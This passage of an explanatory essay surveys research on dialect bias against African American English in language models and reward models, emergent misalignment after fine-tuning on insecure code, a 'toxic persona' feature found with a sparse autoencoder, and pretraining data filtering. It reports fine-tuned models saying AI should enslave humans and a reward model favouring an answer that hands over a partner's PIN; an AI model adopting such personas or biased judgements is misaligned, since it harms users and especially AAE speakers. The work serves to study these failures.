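*P*("lazy" | the AAE version) and *P*("lazy" | the standard version)

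The prompt never mentions race and both versions mean the same thing, so any difference must come from the dialect. A second comparison used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because dialect and subject matter often go together in real life, and the results were similar overall.

The 12 models tested ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives they linked to African American English (AAE) most closely matched the stereotypes of African Americans that Princeton University students had reported in a 1933 study, and were even less favourable on average. GPT-2 and two other older models linked the dialect to "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". When a prompt named African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

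Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models were more likely to match AAE speakers with jobs such as cook or guard, and less likely to match them with jobs such as professor or economist. The strength of a job's link to AAE explained about 19% of the variation in job prestige. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for AAE and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. These rates show that the association can influence a decision, but they don't predict what a model would do with a real case file, because a tweet about a bad dream gives no basis for a verdict.

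Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with text containing random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing didn't fully explain the stereotypes. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen, were enough to trigger them, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

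To see what human feedback changes, the team compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with it. Earlier participants had rated how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2. These are the averages for the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans or with AAE:

| Prompt | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
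| Contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap widens because the overt stereotypes improve, and that change is large and statistically significant. The change in covert stereotypes is small enough to be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that they get worse. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback as well as comparing two otherwise identical models would.

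The paper suggests that developers remove the racism they know to look for. Filters and human raters catch openly racist statements, but the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. Informal text may be one source of the prejudice, since people online sometimes parody AAE to mock its speakers. Deas and colleagues found forum posts in C4 that exaggerate the dialect. A parody needn't contain a slur or a hostile statement, so a toxicity filter could easily miss it. But Hofmann and colleagues didn't trace the stereotypes to particular documents, so this origin remains a hypothesis.

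The newest model they tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and later results are less consistent. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same technique and found that every model it examined linked African Americans to unfavourable traits even when the prompt named them, so the positive associations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed openly are not universal. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matched tweets, either separately or side by side, and found more bias when the tweets were side by side. An employer who asks a model to rank two applicants could therefore get a more biased result than one who asks for separate ratings.

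### Bias in the reward models

The correction can also introduce its own bias. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, which score answers during post-training, on 1,843 prompts from a public benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by up to seven percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Some of the mistakes concerned safety. When a user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored the refusal higher. When the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

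The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is weaker. On the converted texts, all 17 scored standard English higher. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, only six scored standard English higher by a statistically significant margin, while nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant preference. AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of the spelling conversions at only about 3 out of 5, so some of the low scores may reflect awkward text. The human-written pairs are also imperfect evidence, because they came without prompts and were mostly tweets, unlike the answers that reward models normally score.

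When a prompt had been converted to African American English (AAE), all 17 reward models scored an answer in standard English above the same answer in AAE. Using these models in training would probably push an assistant towards standard English whatever dialect the user writes in. Many users may want that, as the African American users did in a study that Deas and colleagues cite. But that preference doesn't justify worse judgements about which reply is safe or helpful.

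In Yang's tests from August 2026, reward models preferred standard English on some topics and AAE on others, which makes a uniform penalty look less likely. In one family of reward models, the average preference switched from standard English to AAE after the underlying model was instruction-tuned. Neither study trained an assistant with the reward models it tested, so it is unclear how much of their bias an assistant would pick up.

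### The toxic persona

Fine-tuning can bring out bad behaviour that post-training appeared to have dealt with. The main example is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, including one that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

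The coding examples contained no opinions about enslaving anyone. They also had no such effect when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model responds to the intent it infers behind the code. It may start to behave in other situations like the kind of person who would secretly give people dangerous code.

If fine-tuning brings out a character the model already had, that character probably comes from pretraining. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model on insecure code, and it became misaligned at a higher rate than its post-trained version. The exact rates are uncertain, because the base model answered everything with code and the team had to present its questions as programming tasks. Still, the base model had no post-training, so post-training can't have created the behaviour there.

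Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched for the character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each active only on certain kinds of text. They trained it on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data and got 2.1 million features. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health and car maintenance, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test questions had increased most. They turned these features up in the original model and down in the misaligned ones to see which features changed the models' behaviour.

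The team called the feature with the strongest effect the toxic persona. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. To interpret it, the team looked for the passages that activated it most in WebText, the corpus of Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2. These were mostly toxic speech by morally dubious characters, often in quotations. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm, including mock advice, satire and scathing reviews.

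Forums contain plenty of sarcasm and some toxic speech, so they may help to form these features, as may novels, fan fiction and news reports that quote unpleasant people. The features tended to stay active over long stretches of text and didn't depend on obvious trigger words. A word blocklist would therefore be a poor way to remove the passages that helped form them, and there is little reason to think that ordinary slang activates the toxic persona.

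Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that make such advice more likely, so the model also takes on their other behaviour. The written reasoning of some models is quite direct evidence for this account, because after training that rewarded wrong answers, it occasionally mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona. Safety training offered little protection in the experiments with example answers, since a version of GPT-4o without it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

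The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in the standard test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer could therefore detect the change earlier by checking the feature as well as the answers.

Retraining on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice, which had nothing to do with programming, reduced the rate to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing the habit that caused it. Some other kinds of misbehaviour also remained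 slightly above their original level after longer retraining.

If so few examples can restore a model's good behaviour, the polite persona must have remained in the model through the bad training. The toxic persona probably remains through the good training in the same way, so quick recovery is weak evidence that it was erased. Recovery also isn't always quick or complete. Xing and colleagues could not fully reverse the effects of junk tweets, even with more text than had caused them.

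The effects of changing the text that forms the personas might last longer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the benefit of adding good examples persisted through post-training, though the examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues didn't pretrain a model without the passages that activate the toxic persona, so it is unclear whether removing them would prevent the persona or whether the model would form a similar one from other descriptions of bad people.

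### Knowledge and disposition

If filtering keeps a model from learning something, later training doesn't have to remove it. *Deep Ignorance* shows that this can work for dangerous facts. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens with or without documents that could teach facts relevant to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The models trained on filtered data did far worse on questions about the dangerous topics and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

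The filtered models also resisted relearning when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times more than safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Some of those later safeguards soon stopped working even when the further training used only harmless text. Judged by how fast a model relearns, filtering came much closer to erasure than the later methods did.

The same paper found no such benefit for toxicity and other harmful behaviour. When it retested the models from Safety Pretraining, those trained on filtered pages weren't consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour than those trained on everything. It proposes that the results differ because knowledge is different from propensity, or disposition. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A disposition, such as a readiness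 to insult people or comply with harmful requests, doesn't require any particular fact, and a model can form it from many kinds of text.

Informal text contains both knowledge and dispositions. The meaning of a coded slur is knowledge, and a model that never encounters the slur can't know it. Contempt for a religious group is a disposition. The hateful pamphlet sentence quoted earlier uses only words found in any newspaper, so a filter would have to remove a great deal of ordinary text to make a model unable to write it. On this view, filtering out a slang dictionary might keep a model from learning certain insults, but the model could still insult people in other words.

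The paper presents the distinction as speculation, and the evidence for it comes from comparing studies that used different models, filters and tests. The filters may also have differed in quality. A document about virology is probably easier to recognise than a hostile remark, and the toxic text that a filter misses could be enough to teach the behaviour. If this explains the difference, a much better toxicity filter might have lasting effects. Researchers could test this by applying both kinds of filter to the same corpus, removing similar amounts of text, and measuring how quickly each resulting model learns what was filtered out.

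Even successful filtering of training data doesn't control the text a model is given later. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance could still use dangerous facts when a prompt contained them. A chatbot trained on polite text could presumably pick up a new slur from a live forum thread in the same way, and whether it repeated the slur would depend on its learned tendencies and its instructions.

Rathi and Radford's experiment shows that filtering training data can leave a model with very little medical knowledge. They replaced individual medical tokens in the data with a placeholder, and their largest model then predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods were more effective on larger models. In conversation, the token-filtered models often gave irrelevant,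 incoherent or false answers to medical questions. One answer claimed that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", then kept repeating the word "bacteria".

Token filtering also made the model easier to train to refuse medical questions, apparently because it only had to notice unfamiliar words. In a further test, the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered models, but they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. This suggests that they recognised medical words as unfamiliar but had learned little about what the words meant.

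Most insults consist of familiar words, which may be why filtering toxic text hasn't made models easier to correct. But the type of content isn't the whole explanation, because the model filtered by document also lacked medical knowledge and still struggled to tell which questions to refuse. This may be because medical words were still scattered through the documents that the filter kept, so an unfamiliar word was a less clear sign that a question should be refused. Toxicity filters normally work on whole documents too, which could explain some of their poor results. Nobody has yet replaced individual hostile words or phrases with a placeholder in the same way and then trained the model to decline to write insults.

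Such an experiment would need to include AAE. If the filter wrongly removed harmless words typical of the dialect, the model would be unfamiliar with them. Training it to refuse hostile requests might then teach it to refuse ordinary questions from AAE speakers too.
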